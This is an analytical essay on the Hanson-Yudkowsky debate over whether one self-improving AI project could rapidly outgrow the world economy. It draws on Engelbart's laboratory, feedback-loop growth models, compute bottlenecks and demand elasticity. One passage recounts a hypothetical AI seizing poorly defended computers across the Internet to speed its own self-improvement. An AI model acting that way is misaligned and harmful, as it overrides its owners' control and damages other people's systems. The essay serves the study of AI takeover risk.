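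Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they had different views of what makes cases similar. Hanson held that humans, farming and industry belong together under the categories of growth economics, which thousands of researchers have tested over decades. Yudkowsky thought that calling all three, and self-improving AI, "singularities" nearly assumed the conclusion. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either because it has killed other people or because we know what its poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second kind of reasoning would work for a creature that nobody had seen before.

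### Doubts about growth modes

Ben Garfinkel, who started the thread *Does economic history point toward a singularity* in 2020, questions the record that both men were arguing about. His main target was the theory that growth has accelerated continuously as the economy has become larger. He tested it on population estimates with the equation

(d*P*/d*t*)/*P* = *aP*<sup>*b*</sup>

The left side is the growth rate of the population *P*. It is constant if *b* is zero and rises with population if *b* is above zero. Starting from 10,000 BC and adding later dates one at a time, he found no clear sign that *b* was above zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals changed this, mostly because of a single early estimate. He put little trust in the result because the data are poor. As far as he could tell, one widely used set of figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came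 from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Garfinkel leans towards a break around the industrial revolution, which favours Hanson. But he doubts that growth before it was steadily exponential. He thinks growth in each earlier era was more likely irregular, beneath some rough upper limit, especially before farming, when human evolution and climate may have mattered most. Many regional archaeological records show a burst of growth followed by a flat or falling population. This weakens the argument from generations per doubling, since a 900-year average may describe few of the centuries it covers. The arguments from copying and interdependence do not depend on regular growth modes.

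Others in the thread defended continuous acceleration. Christiano argued that a model with three separate modes needs extra assumptions and still fits the period since 1500 badly. He also said a break could appear without any sudden discovery if a small group grew much faster than the world for a long time, because the total would hardly change until the group was a large part of it. UberTool's share of world output would follow the same curve. David Roodman, who had modelled the long-run data, was open to growth in bursts but had seen no simple theory that would produce them. He said that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means the seeds of every later economic revolution existed at the start.

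Garfinkel's strongest evidence for a break is how local the industrial revolution was. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times Britain's population, yet Britain produced far more than its share of the key innovations. That supports the first half of the UberTool scenario, in which a small group starts a new mode of growth. The decline Hanson describes concerns only how much of the gain such a group can keep.

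## Douglas Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson's real-world candidate for UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. Engelbart was an electrical engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. According to *Douglas Carl Engelbart* (Barnes, 1997), he had already rejected money as a goal when he decided in 1951 to devote his career to helping people cope with complex and urgent problems. By 1968 his team had a working computer system whose main features took about thirty years to become common. The laboratory broke up in the 1970s without displacing other organizations.

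### Tools for people who make tools

In the early 1960s, programmers usually punched their instructions onto cards and waited for a machine to process them. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed that people work at a screen, with a computer responding minute by minute. In its example, an architect draws a building on a three-foot screen, moves it to fit the hillside better, and has the computer check whether sunlight reflected off the windows will dazzle drivers. Much of the computer's work is storing, rearranging and displaying the architect's ideas.

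The machine was only part of Engelbart's plan, because he believed that people solve hard problems with a combination of physical tools, language, working methods and training, and that improving one leads to improvements in the others. He doubted that intelligence was what limited a person's effectiveness. He saw no reason why better tools and methods could not improve thinking as much as travel had improved since the days of horses and sailing boats.

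Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They already worked with computers, and anyone could test their programs by running them. The research also required a lot of programming, so a tool that helped programmers would speed up the search for the next tool. He called this the plan's "regenerative feature".

Engelbart wanted four to six people to work on making themselves better at that same work. They would build tools quickly and roughly, because each improvement would help with the next and early ideas might turn out to be wrong. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for outside users. The first system would include a kit that let users extend it themselves, which is the kind of product UberTool would be least willing to sell.

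### One turn of the loop

Engelbart called this method bootstrapping. The team's main product was the oNLine System, or NLS, which they used to write, file and link their own documents. Their move to a new computer in 1970 shows how bootstrapping worked.

The team had already written a program called Tree Meta for making compilers, which translate a programming language into instructions for a particular machine. A programmer described the compiler they wanted, and Tree Meta produced it. The team used Tree Meta to get started on each new machine, including the PDP-10 it adopted that year, and rewrote NLS to run there. Programmers and managers then did their daily work in the new version. They could comment on each other's documents from any terminal, look up how a feature had developed, and file their ideas in a permanent record called the Journal. This helped them plan and write the next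 version.

Barnes reports that the system changed every six to eight months. The staff had to keep learning new roles and methods, and psychologists joined the team to observe how they coped. The loop did not include the computer, which the team had to buy from the Digital Equipment Corporation.

### From thirty-five people to one

SRI and an Air Force research office supported the 1962 report. In 1963, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), arranged funding for a laboratory. Robert Taylor added money from NASA. Barnes's history of the laboratory and Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) give no annual budgets, but some equipment prices are known. The first minicomputer cost more than $100,000, and TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* (1998) gives the cost of building a display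 as $80,000 in 1968 dollars.

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart and his team of 16 demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage with a mouse in one hand and a five-key keyset in the other, operating a computer about 30 miles away while a 20-foot screen showed the results. He collapsed a text into an outline, showed links between documents, and discussed a shared document with a colleague who appeared on video. The demonstration used most of his grant money. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby recalls going up to the technical lead afterwards to offer his help, and he later worked for Engelbart. The commercial computer industry considered the system impractical.

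The team grew to about 30 people by 1969 and about 35 at its peak. Engelbart had volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, hoping that its users would adopt NLS. Many of them wanted only a library. Bardini and Friedewald quote a 1973 memo in which a manager, Richard Watson, admitted that the team often saw the network's needs in terms of NLS and so sometimes failed to meet them. Other researchers used simpler email programs instead.

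Several veterans, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1972 Engelbart required his staff to attend weekly discussion groups, where some complained about his leadership and the laboratory's unclear goals. One programmer later wrote a memo suggesting that Engelbart was deliberately causing confusion to provoke a breakthrough.

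ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how Congress had by then told the Defense Department to support only research with a direct military purpose, which may have contributed to ARPA's decision. The staff fell to a dozen, and eventually only Engelbart was left. SRI sold the system to Tymshare in 1977 or 1978. The Air Force used it under the name Augment, but it lost business in the 1980s as personal computers spread.

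### No measure of the team's own speed

In the team's tests, the mouse beat the light pen and the joystick at placing a cursor on a screen. Engelbart reported that people could work usefully with the keyset after less than five hours of practice. Neither history reports any measurement of how quickly the team improved its own tools, or whether it got faster at improving them.

Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought a team making progress would notice without sophisticated measurement. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time for "more science".

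The missing measurement matters because Hanson judges the team's productivity by what later happened to the team. Suppose the team produced ten versions of its system, each making it 10 percent faster at producing the next. It would end up about 2.6 times as productive, with 35 people doing the work of about 90. A historian could easily miss a gain of that size, and it would still be far too small to threaten the computer industry. Even a measured gain would be hard to attribute to the software rather than to the team's commitment. Nielsen (2015), in slides on Engelbart's report, notes that a committed person with bad tools is often much more effective than an uncommitted person with great ones.

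A much faster loop would have been easy to notice. If the team's productivity relative to the rest of the industry had doubled every year from the demonstration until ARPA withdrew, it would have risen 64-fold.

### Thousands of small insights

Engelbart seemed to have what an UberTool needs. He understood the possibilities of computers long before most people did, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson attributes the team's failure to the lack of a large community to supply the thousands of small insights that tools need. He doubts that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. A demonstration shows what a tool does but not most of the details that make it work well.

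The history of the mouse supports him. Engelbart meant people to use it with the keyset, pointing with one hand and typing commands with the other. Researchers at PARC paired it with an ordinary keyboard and made the system easier to learn. This combination spread, although Engelbart saw no sense in it. Bardini and Friedewald credit PARC, Apple, Microsoft, the physics laboratory CERN and the browser company Netscape with finishing what Engelbart began.

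Engelbart's team used its own system all day, which gave it plenty of feedback from people who made software but did not teach it what ARPANET users wanted. UberTool would have the same difficulty when it entered other industries.

The case is weaker evidence that a small team could never find the small insights itself, because Engelbart's laboratory had only about a decade, used slow and expensive machines, and lost some of its best people partway through. Hanson also said he could not recall any small team gaining sudden power through tools that improved each other, and asked why a self-improving AI should be more plausible.

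### "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive"

Yudkowsky first responded to Hanson's example by asking, "With a mouse?" In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) guessed that a computer might make someone 10 percent better at various problems, including some involving computers. He wrote that the outcome might have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern office workers were only 10 percent more productive than those of the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he was concerned with gains that help people make better tools, and that most office work doesn't involve making tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse, since some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor that doesn't require one.

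He gave a fuller answer the next day in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". After reading the opening of the 1962 report, he could see why a tool meant to make its users smarter might look like an UberTool. But he thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking consists of handling words and symbols, and underestimated how much the brain does without our noticing.

Yudkowsky's example is cutting and pasting text, which Engelbart rightly thought would be much better than retyping it. Suppose Engelbart expected this to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their mental effort went into using the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent, because writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments. Inventing better software also depends mostly on this kind of thinking, so the tools did little to speed up their own improvement.

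Yudkowsky bases this criticism on a single paper and admits that he is reading "heavily between the lines." Engelbart did mention unconscious mental processing, and he argued that researchers could start building useful systems before they understood how the mind works. But he also believed that intelligence was probably not what held people back, which is very close to the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

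Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined users as capable as himself. Most software has less gifted designers, and adding more of them doesn't necessarily help. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in the Windows Vista shutdown menu, and after more than a year they had produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. This is also a caution for Hanson's argument, which requires a large community to be able to combine its small insights.

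Yudkowsky expected that Engelbart would have failed even if he had kept everything secret and sold only services. If a team becomes 50 percent more productive, and this leads to further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent, the team ends up 67 percent more productive, which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many people. If the team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making that work 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 percent.

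Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that Engelbart's team depended on outsiders for most of its progress. Hanson thinks useful tools generally need many contributors. Yudkowsky thinks the team needed outsiders because its tools could not do its thinking, and that a tool that was itself a mind might be able to. The laboratory never had such a tool, so its history cannot settle the disagreement.

### Business, interfaces, hardware and openness

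Poor management and a lack of business sense explain much of the break-up. The laboratory depended on grants, its staff quarrelled over its purpose, and it tried to do research and run a public service on the same system. Yudkowsky remarks that Engelbart doesn't seem to have tried to be Bill Gates. A better manager might have kept the team together and found paying customers, but that alone would not have made the tools better at improving tools.

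NLS was also hard to learn. TidBITS reports that keysets never caught on because they take practice, and compares learning such tools to moving from a tricycle to a bicycle. This difficulty helps explain why NLS did not spread. It would matter less to UberTool, which could train its own staff, but Engelbart's team had learned to use NLS and still did not pull far ahead.

Slow hardware is a better explanation for the weak loop, because it delayed the team's own work. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes one computer with about 200 kilobytes of memory serving twelve workstations. Keeping the display equipment running took one and a half people's time. Better programming tools could do little to make computer chips cheaper. Other companies eventually made cheap computers, which took away Augment's customers.

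The team did not try to keep its work secret. It demonstrated the work in public, published papers, and wrote reports that NASA distributed "in the interest of information exchange" (Engelbart, *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, 1969, title page). Engelbart later described bootstrapping as a strategy for "networks of organizations" working together.

Because the team shared its ideas openly, PARC could build on them within a few years, but most of the industry ignored them for much longer. Engelbart therefore had something like the lead time that UberTool would try to get through secrecy. His team did not use that time to grow, which suggests that keeping the technology private would not have been enough.

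### What one failure can show

Engelbart's laboratory tested, without proper measurement, whether a small team could rapidly improve its tools by using them. It did not test a plan for displacing the rest of the economy, because Engelbart never sought to take over anything.

One failure is strong evidence only against a confident prediction of success. Suppose one person had given such a team a 90 percent chance of pulling far ahead, and another had given it 1 percent. The failure multiplies the odds in favour of the 1 percent estimate by about ten. It barely helps anyone choose between 1 percent and one in a thousand. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand chance with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 independent failures. Such small chances matter because Hanson's venture capitalist might invest even if success were very unlikely.

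| Condition | Engelbart's laboratory |
|---|---|
| Compounding | Weak: frequent new versions, but no visible acceleration |
| Generality | Broad in aim, but mainly programming and documents in practice |
| Self-sufficiency | Poor: money, computers and most technical progress came from outside |
| Exclusivity | None by design, though most of the industry was slow to copy |
| Room to grow | Hardly tested: about 35 people at most, all dependent on grants |
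| Rivalry | Weak: other companies gained from the team's ideas |

Later software companies had the customers, cheap computers and business skills that Engelbart lacked. But TidBITS observed in 1998 that companies making productivity tools seldom used them more productively than the general public. Microsoft became one of the world's largest companies by selling its tools to others.

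## A self-improving AI project

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done little to speed up their own improvement because they left the hardest thinking to people. An AI that could do AI research would do that thinking too. Hanson had this case in mind when he asked about UberTool, with one AI project going from weak to dominant before anyone else can react.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every mental task could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself a mental task. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

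In "Setting the Stage", one of the posts he and Yudkowsky exchanged in November 2008, Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Yudkowsky expected the rise to be fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, meaning that one project would leave all the others behind. Most of his critics doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that it would be local. The UberTool scenario also requires one project to pull away from the rest.

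### An improver that improves

People invented farming, writing and computers with brains that hardly changed, and nobody could use these inventions to enlarge or rewire a brain. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky argues that if unchanging brains produced roughly exponential growth, an AI that used its discoveries to improve its own algorithms should do better, because those discoveries would also make it a better researcher.

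In "Sustained Strong Recursion," he explained the difference with a story about a man who buys a $10,000 bond. The man spends the $500 it pays every year and believes he is benefiting from compound interest. After 50 years he has spent $25,000 and still has his $10,000. If he had reinvested the payments at the same 5 percent, he would have about $115,000. A self-improving AI would reinvest its gains and also raise the interest rate.

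Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. In "What Core Argument?" he wrote that dozens of factors in an economy speed each other up, yet the economy as a whole usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can show growth to infinity. He guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to double about 60 times in roughly a week, or once every 2.8 hours. UberTool needed only 23 doublings to grow from $10 million a year to half of world output.

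The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already tried something similar. In the early 1980s he wrote EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb to find better ones and could change even the rules that guided this search. It helped Lenat win a national war-game championship two years running, but then it ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky thought this happened because each improvement had led to too few new ones.

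### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

How many further improvements must each improvement to an AI lead to for the process to sustain itself? Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced this question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies down if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Fermi's team let this average, *k*, rise to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later.

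The reaction grew so slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, *k* is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. In what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, *k* is below 1 because returns diminish steeply. Suppose a million units of work produce a gain equal to the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8 units. Adding those 13.8 units to the next round of work raises the gain by about one part in a million.

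If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an intelligence combustion, in which AIs gradually speed up the economy and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. An intelligence explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and improvements that take effect quickly, such as better software or more time on existing computers. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case is that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each gain in intelligence.

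In "Hard Takeoff" he argues that a project could cross the threshold suddenly, by finding one missing insight or by getting far more computing power. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to make the changes it has already planned, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet. With a thousand times as many processors, and the work divided perfectly among them, the changes would take 18 days. He thinks an AI would probably either stall or quickly surpass its makers, because growth at a pace people could follow would need an unlikely balance between improvement and diminishing returns.

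Hanson replied in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" that business plans in the dotcom years had the same shape. Their sales forecasts stayed flat for a while and then shot up, and investors had learned to distrust them.

Fermi's reactor also partly supports Hanson. Its reaction rate took two minutes to double even after it crossed the threshold, because it crossed by a tiny margin. A project whose *k* rose only slightly above 1 would also speed up gradually, and its rivals would have time to notice. Yudkowsky's "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" allows for a smoother path, in which researchers push an AI steadily up to average human ability because it cannot yet improve itself. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise, but it resembles the past decade of AI progress more closely.

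### A few large insights or many small ones

In 2011 the two men debated in person whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had. In his summary, "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson traces the disagreement to their different views of how large the undiscovered insights into building a mind are.

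Suppose a team finds an insight so powerful that its AI can look for the next one faster than all the other teams combined. The AI rebuilds itself around each discovery and becomes extremely good at learning. Within weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world. Hanson accepted that this would be a takeover, but he doubted that single insights are so powerful. He also didn't count the general advantages of software, such as code that a program can edit, as a reason for one team to pull ahead, because every competing AI team would have them.

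Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect large insights. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that some general ability is worth improving. People also make systematic errors in reasoning, and the invention of science helped many unrelated fields at once. Hanson answered that mental abilities could be correlated for other reasons, such as how well supplied a brain is overall, and that many apparent errors may come from shortcuts that save time and effort.

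Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in the same way about Lenat's next project. After EURISKO, Lenat decided that the main thing programs lacked was knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, whose staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand. Hanson praised the project in "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon, because he saw no real intelligence in it to scale up.

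Hanson's main evidence came from innovation in general. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he said that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that this pattern is similar in every academic field. The best available locomotive also improved mostly in small steps over time. Citations are a weak test because they measure attention, and one paper may matter far more than its share of citations suggests.

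Modern language models don't fit Yudkowsky's or Hanson's picture very well. They use a general method of learning instead of hand-written facts like Cyc's, and this favours Yudkowsky. But they learn from enormous amounts of text recording what people already knew, as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest. The transformer, the design behind most of them, was a large insight, but Google researchers published it in 2017, and competitors built some of the most successful products based on it.

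Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks much too slow, but a whole field can progress faster than he expected without one project getting far ahead of the others.

### Copying, trade and isolation

Yudkowsky gave a reason why AI projects might share less than other firms do. He pointed out in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that nobody sold ready-made knowledge that a programmer could plug into any AI. Two AIs with the same design might each see an apple for the first time and store what they learned in forms that the other could not use. The problem would be worse for AIs with different designs, so each AI would depend mainly on its own discoveries.

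Hanson expected the designs to converge. He wrote in "Shared AI Wins" that a new technology usually starts in many styles, as when some early cars ran on steam. Later most makers settle on a few standards, and those who keep an unusual design tend to fall behind. The transformer's spread fits this account. Language models can also learn from text that other models produce, even when their internal representations differ, which avoids much of the problem in the apple example.

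His objection to isolation goes back to a 1999 essay, which he reposted in November 2008 as "Dreams of Autarky". The essay is about futurists' fondness for self-sufficient things, such as space colonies that support themselves and tiny factories that can make anything. Real economies have moved the other way, as people specialise and buy nearly everything they use. He thought people who imagined an AI outgrowing the world on its own were making the same mistake.

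*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each new step takes more work, if more people work in parallel and use one another's methods. A project that does a tenth of a field's research would have to become ten times as productive to keep up the field's pace alone. A secret project would not necessarily need so large a gain, because it could keep its own results private and still read what others publish.

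### A model of the feedback loop

Economists can state the dispute about diminishing returns more exactly. Let *A* be research ability, which here means how efficient the AI software is, and let *S* be the effort that goes into improving it. A common model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

where *c* is a constant. The power *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The power *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

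When people do the research and their number stays the same, the growth of *A* slows as *A* rises. To keep growth steady, they have to increase their effort, and each doubling of effort then brings *r* = *λ*/*β* doublings of *A*.

If AI supplies the effort, *S* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. This rises with *A* only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the last. The table uses a *β* of 1 and an assumed first doubling time of six months.

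| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2 years 11 months |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1 year |

When *r* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings occur in less than four years in the model. No real system could do this, so growth must reach some limit. The model also shows that an *r* above 1 is not enough to produce Yudkowsky's week. With an *r* of 1.2, the first doubling would have to take less than a day for Hanson's 60 doublings to fit into a week.

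The formula also assumes that each improvement helps immediately. In practice, a developer has to train, test and install a new system before it can help with the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay to a similar model. Its version of *k* is the extra research productivity from an improvement divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev finds that a small gain can grow by at most a factor of *k* in each development cycle, however much effort a project adds. If *k* is 1.2 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain takes at least about two years to double.

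Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats the time it takes to go around the loop as a neglected factor. It concludes that it is harder for growth to approach infinity at a fixed date than recent economic models suggest, although growth can be faster than exponential without doing so.

### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and improving the software doesn't give them more computers. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that *S* is the square root of their product. If the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the thinking raises *S* by only 41 percent. Growth then accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

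The limit is stricter if nothing can replace an experiment. Suppose a research step takes ten days, with six for thinking and programming and four for waiting for results. An AI that thought and programmed instantly would still have to wait four days, so it could speed up research at most 2.5-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this point. One estimate is that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. That estimate doesn't measure how well clever planning could replace experiments, and an attempt to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

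Training may be a bottleneck too, because many algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case to show how this could stop the loop. In it, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until the project gets more training compute.

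Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the software. If two necessary processes cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's computing power can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, which could look like the start of an explosion.

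A project has ways around these limits. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, and a better researcher runs fewer useless experiments. The project could also sell its services and buy more computers, but it would then depend on chipmakers and their suppliers, who would grow along with it.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three cases: an explosion in software alone, one that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs more chip production as well. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack one to spread it across many countries and industries. Scarce computing power therefore makes the UberTool scenario less likely, both by slowing the leader and by giving others a share of its growth.

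### How strong is the feedback?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below 1. They warn that the measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

Cunningham and colleagues get a central value of about 1 for AI as a whole. They assume that research effort, including staff and computers, has tripled every year. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, meaning that developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to train a model of the same ability. Each doubling of effort has therefore gone with about one doubling of efficiency.

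This *r* alone would determine whether the loop sustains itself if AI did all the research and nothing else were scarce. But people still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also need to know how much a better model adds to it. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop would sustain itself, without more people or computers, if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

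Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent per point. It comes from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from using AI, spread over the 16 points by which models had improved since early 2025. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency leads to just over half of another doubling, then about a third, and so on until the effect fades. Even below the threshold, the feedback would make steady progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

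The result depends heavily on the inputs. The next table shows the result for other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and for a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in another survey. A value above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Loop strength with a twofold gain | Loop strength with a fourfold gain |
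|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Threefold | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and research as a whole speeds up by less than engineering tasks do. But they think each point of ability has recently been adding more than it used to, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current feedback. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

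More direct evidence is scarce. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that AI agents already make training and other software more efficient, usually without improving the research process itself. Programs that do improve their own methods have shown promise in coding, but it is still unclear how much they can help frontier AI research. We can't settle the question from the pace of progress either, because Burtsev shows that a field can advance quickly on people and computers alone, and that a loop just past its threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

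A strong self-improvement loop might also speed up only a narrow range of work. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in most of the economy.

### A fast field or a runaway project

None of these estimates covers whether the gains would stay with one project. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in effective computing power was by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among people with strong forecasting records. Those figures are about the speed of AI progress in general, so we can't use them to judge whether Hanson's 1 percent was too low.

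Acceleration can widen a lead even when the leader has no special insight. Suppose two projects follow the same path and stay three months apart, with an *r* of 1.2 and a *β* of 1. The leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's while a doubling takes six months, about five times as efficient once a doubling takes a month, and about 140 times as efficient once it takes a week. With an *r* of 0.7, the same delay would give the leader a smaller and smaller relative advantage.

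This is a better argument for a runaway project than one based on differences between AI designs, but it needs a very long run of improvement. By the time a doubling took a week, software would be about 12 million times as efficient as at the start, and a shortage of computers could end the race well before that. The argument also requires the follower to copy nothing during those three months, even though the leader's methods would become more valuable to it every week.

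Sharing could itself drive the acceleration. In Burtsev's model, a group of projects can sustain growth together even if none of them could do so alone. For example, if each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other, the total is 1.1 and their combined gains grow. Without sharing, each laboratory's gains would fade.

If one laboratory stops sharing but still reads the other's work, the open laboratory's gains fade because it gets nothing back, and the secretive one soon has little new to read. Secrecy would therefore end the acceleration that made the lead valuable, unless the secretive laboratory could pass the threshold on its own.

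| Condition | One self-improving AI project |
|---|---|
| Compounding | Uncertain: most estimates of the current loop are too weak to sustain it, but it may be getting stronger |
| Generality | Potentially very broad, though early gains may favour programming and mathematics |
| Self-sufficiency | Doubtful: the project needs chips, data and other people's research |
| Exclusivity | Poor for major ideas so far, better for code that stays on the owner's servers |
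| Room to grow | Fast on existing computers, slower once the project needs new ones |
| Rivalry | Mixed: suppliers and customers gain, unless the AI learns to replace them |

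## Turning a lead into most of world output

A project that pulls far ahead in research still has to turn its lead into goods. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader quoted an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even a gain of that size would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. Multiplying $1 billion by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, about a tenth of a $100 trillion world economy.

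That sum values the team's output at today's prices, but few goods would keep their price if someone suddenly offered 10,000 times as much of them.

### Selling 10,000 times as much

Suppose the leader and the rest of the world sell different goods. Let *q* be the quantity the leader sells divided by the quantity everyone else sells, and let *p* be the leader's price divided by everyone else's. To raise *q*, the leader has to lower *p*. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers switch. If σ is 2, cutting *p* by 1 percent raises *q* by about 2 percent.

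If σ is the same at every price, *p* changes in proportion to *q*<sup>−1/σ</sup>. The leader's sales in money, divided by everyone else's, equal *p* × *q*, so they change in proportion to

*q*<sup>1 − 1/σ</sup> = *q*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>

The table shows what happens when *q* rises 10,000-fold. Its last column gives roughly how many times *q* would have to double for a team to go from a ten-millionth of the world's sales to half.

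| σ | Leader's relative price | Leader's relative sales in money | Doublings of *q* to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 100-million-fold | Fall 10,000-fold | No number is enough |
| 1 | Falls 10,000-fold | Stay the same | No number is enough |
| 2 | Falls 100-fold | Rise 100-fold | 47 |
| 2.6 | Falls 35-fold | Rise 290-fold | 38 |
| 5 | Falls sixfold | Rise 1,600-fold | 29 |
| Identical goods | Stays the same | Rise 10,000-fold | 23 |

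Salt probably has a low σ, since people would not eat much more of it if it were almost free. A leader in salt could avoid ruining itself by stopping production before the price collapsed, but it could not grow much by making more salt. Hanson's CES model uses the same formula, and his power of 0.094 for the transition to industry corresponds to a σ of about 1.1. At that value, a 10,000-fold rise in relative quantity raises relative sales only 2.4-fold.

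UberTool's plan avoids much of this problem because the firm enters other firms' industries. Buyers hardly care who made a steel bar, so UberTool could take the whole steel market by charging slightly less than other mills. It could then do the same in cloth and shipping. But to get the full benefit of its extra output, it would have to make nearly everything that others make.

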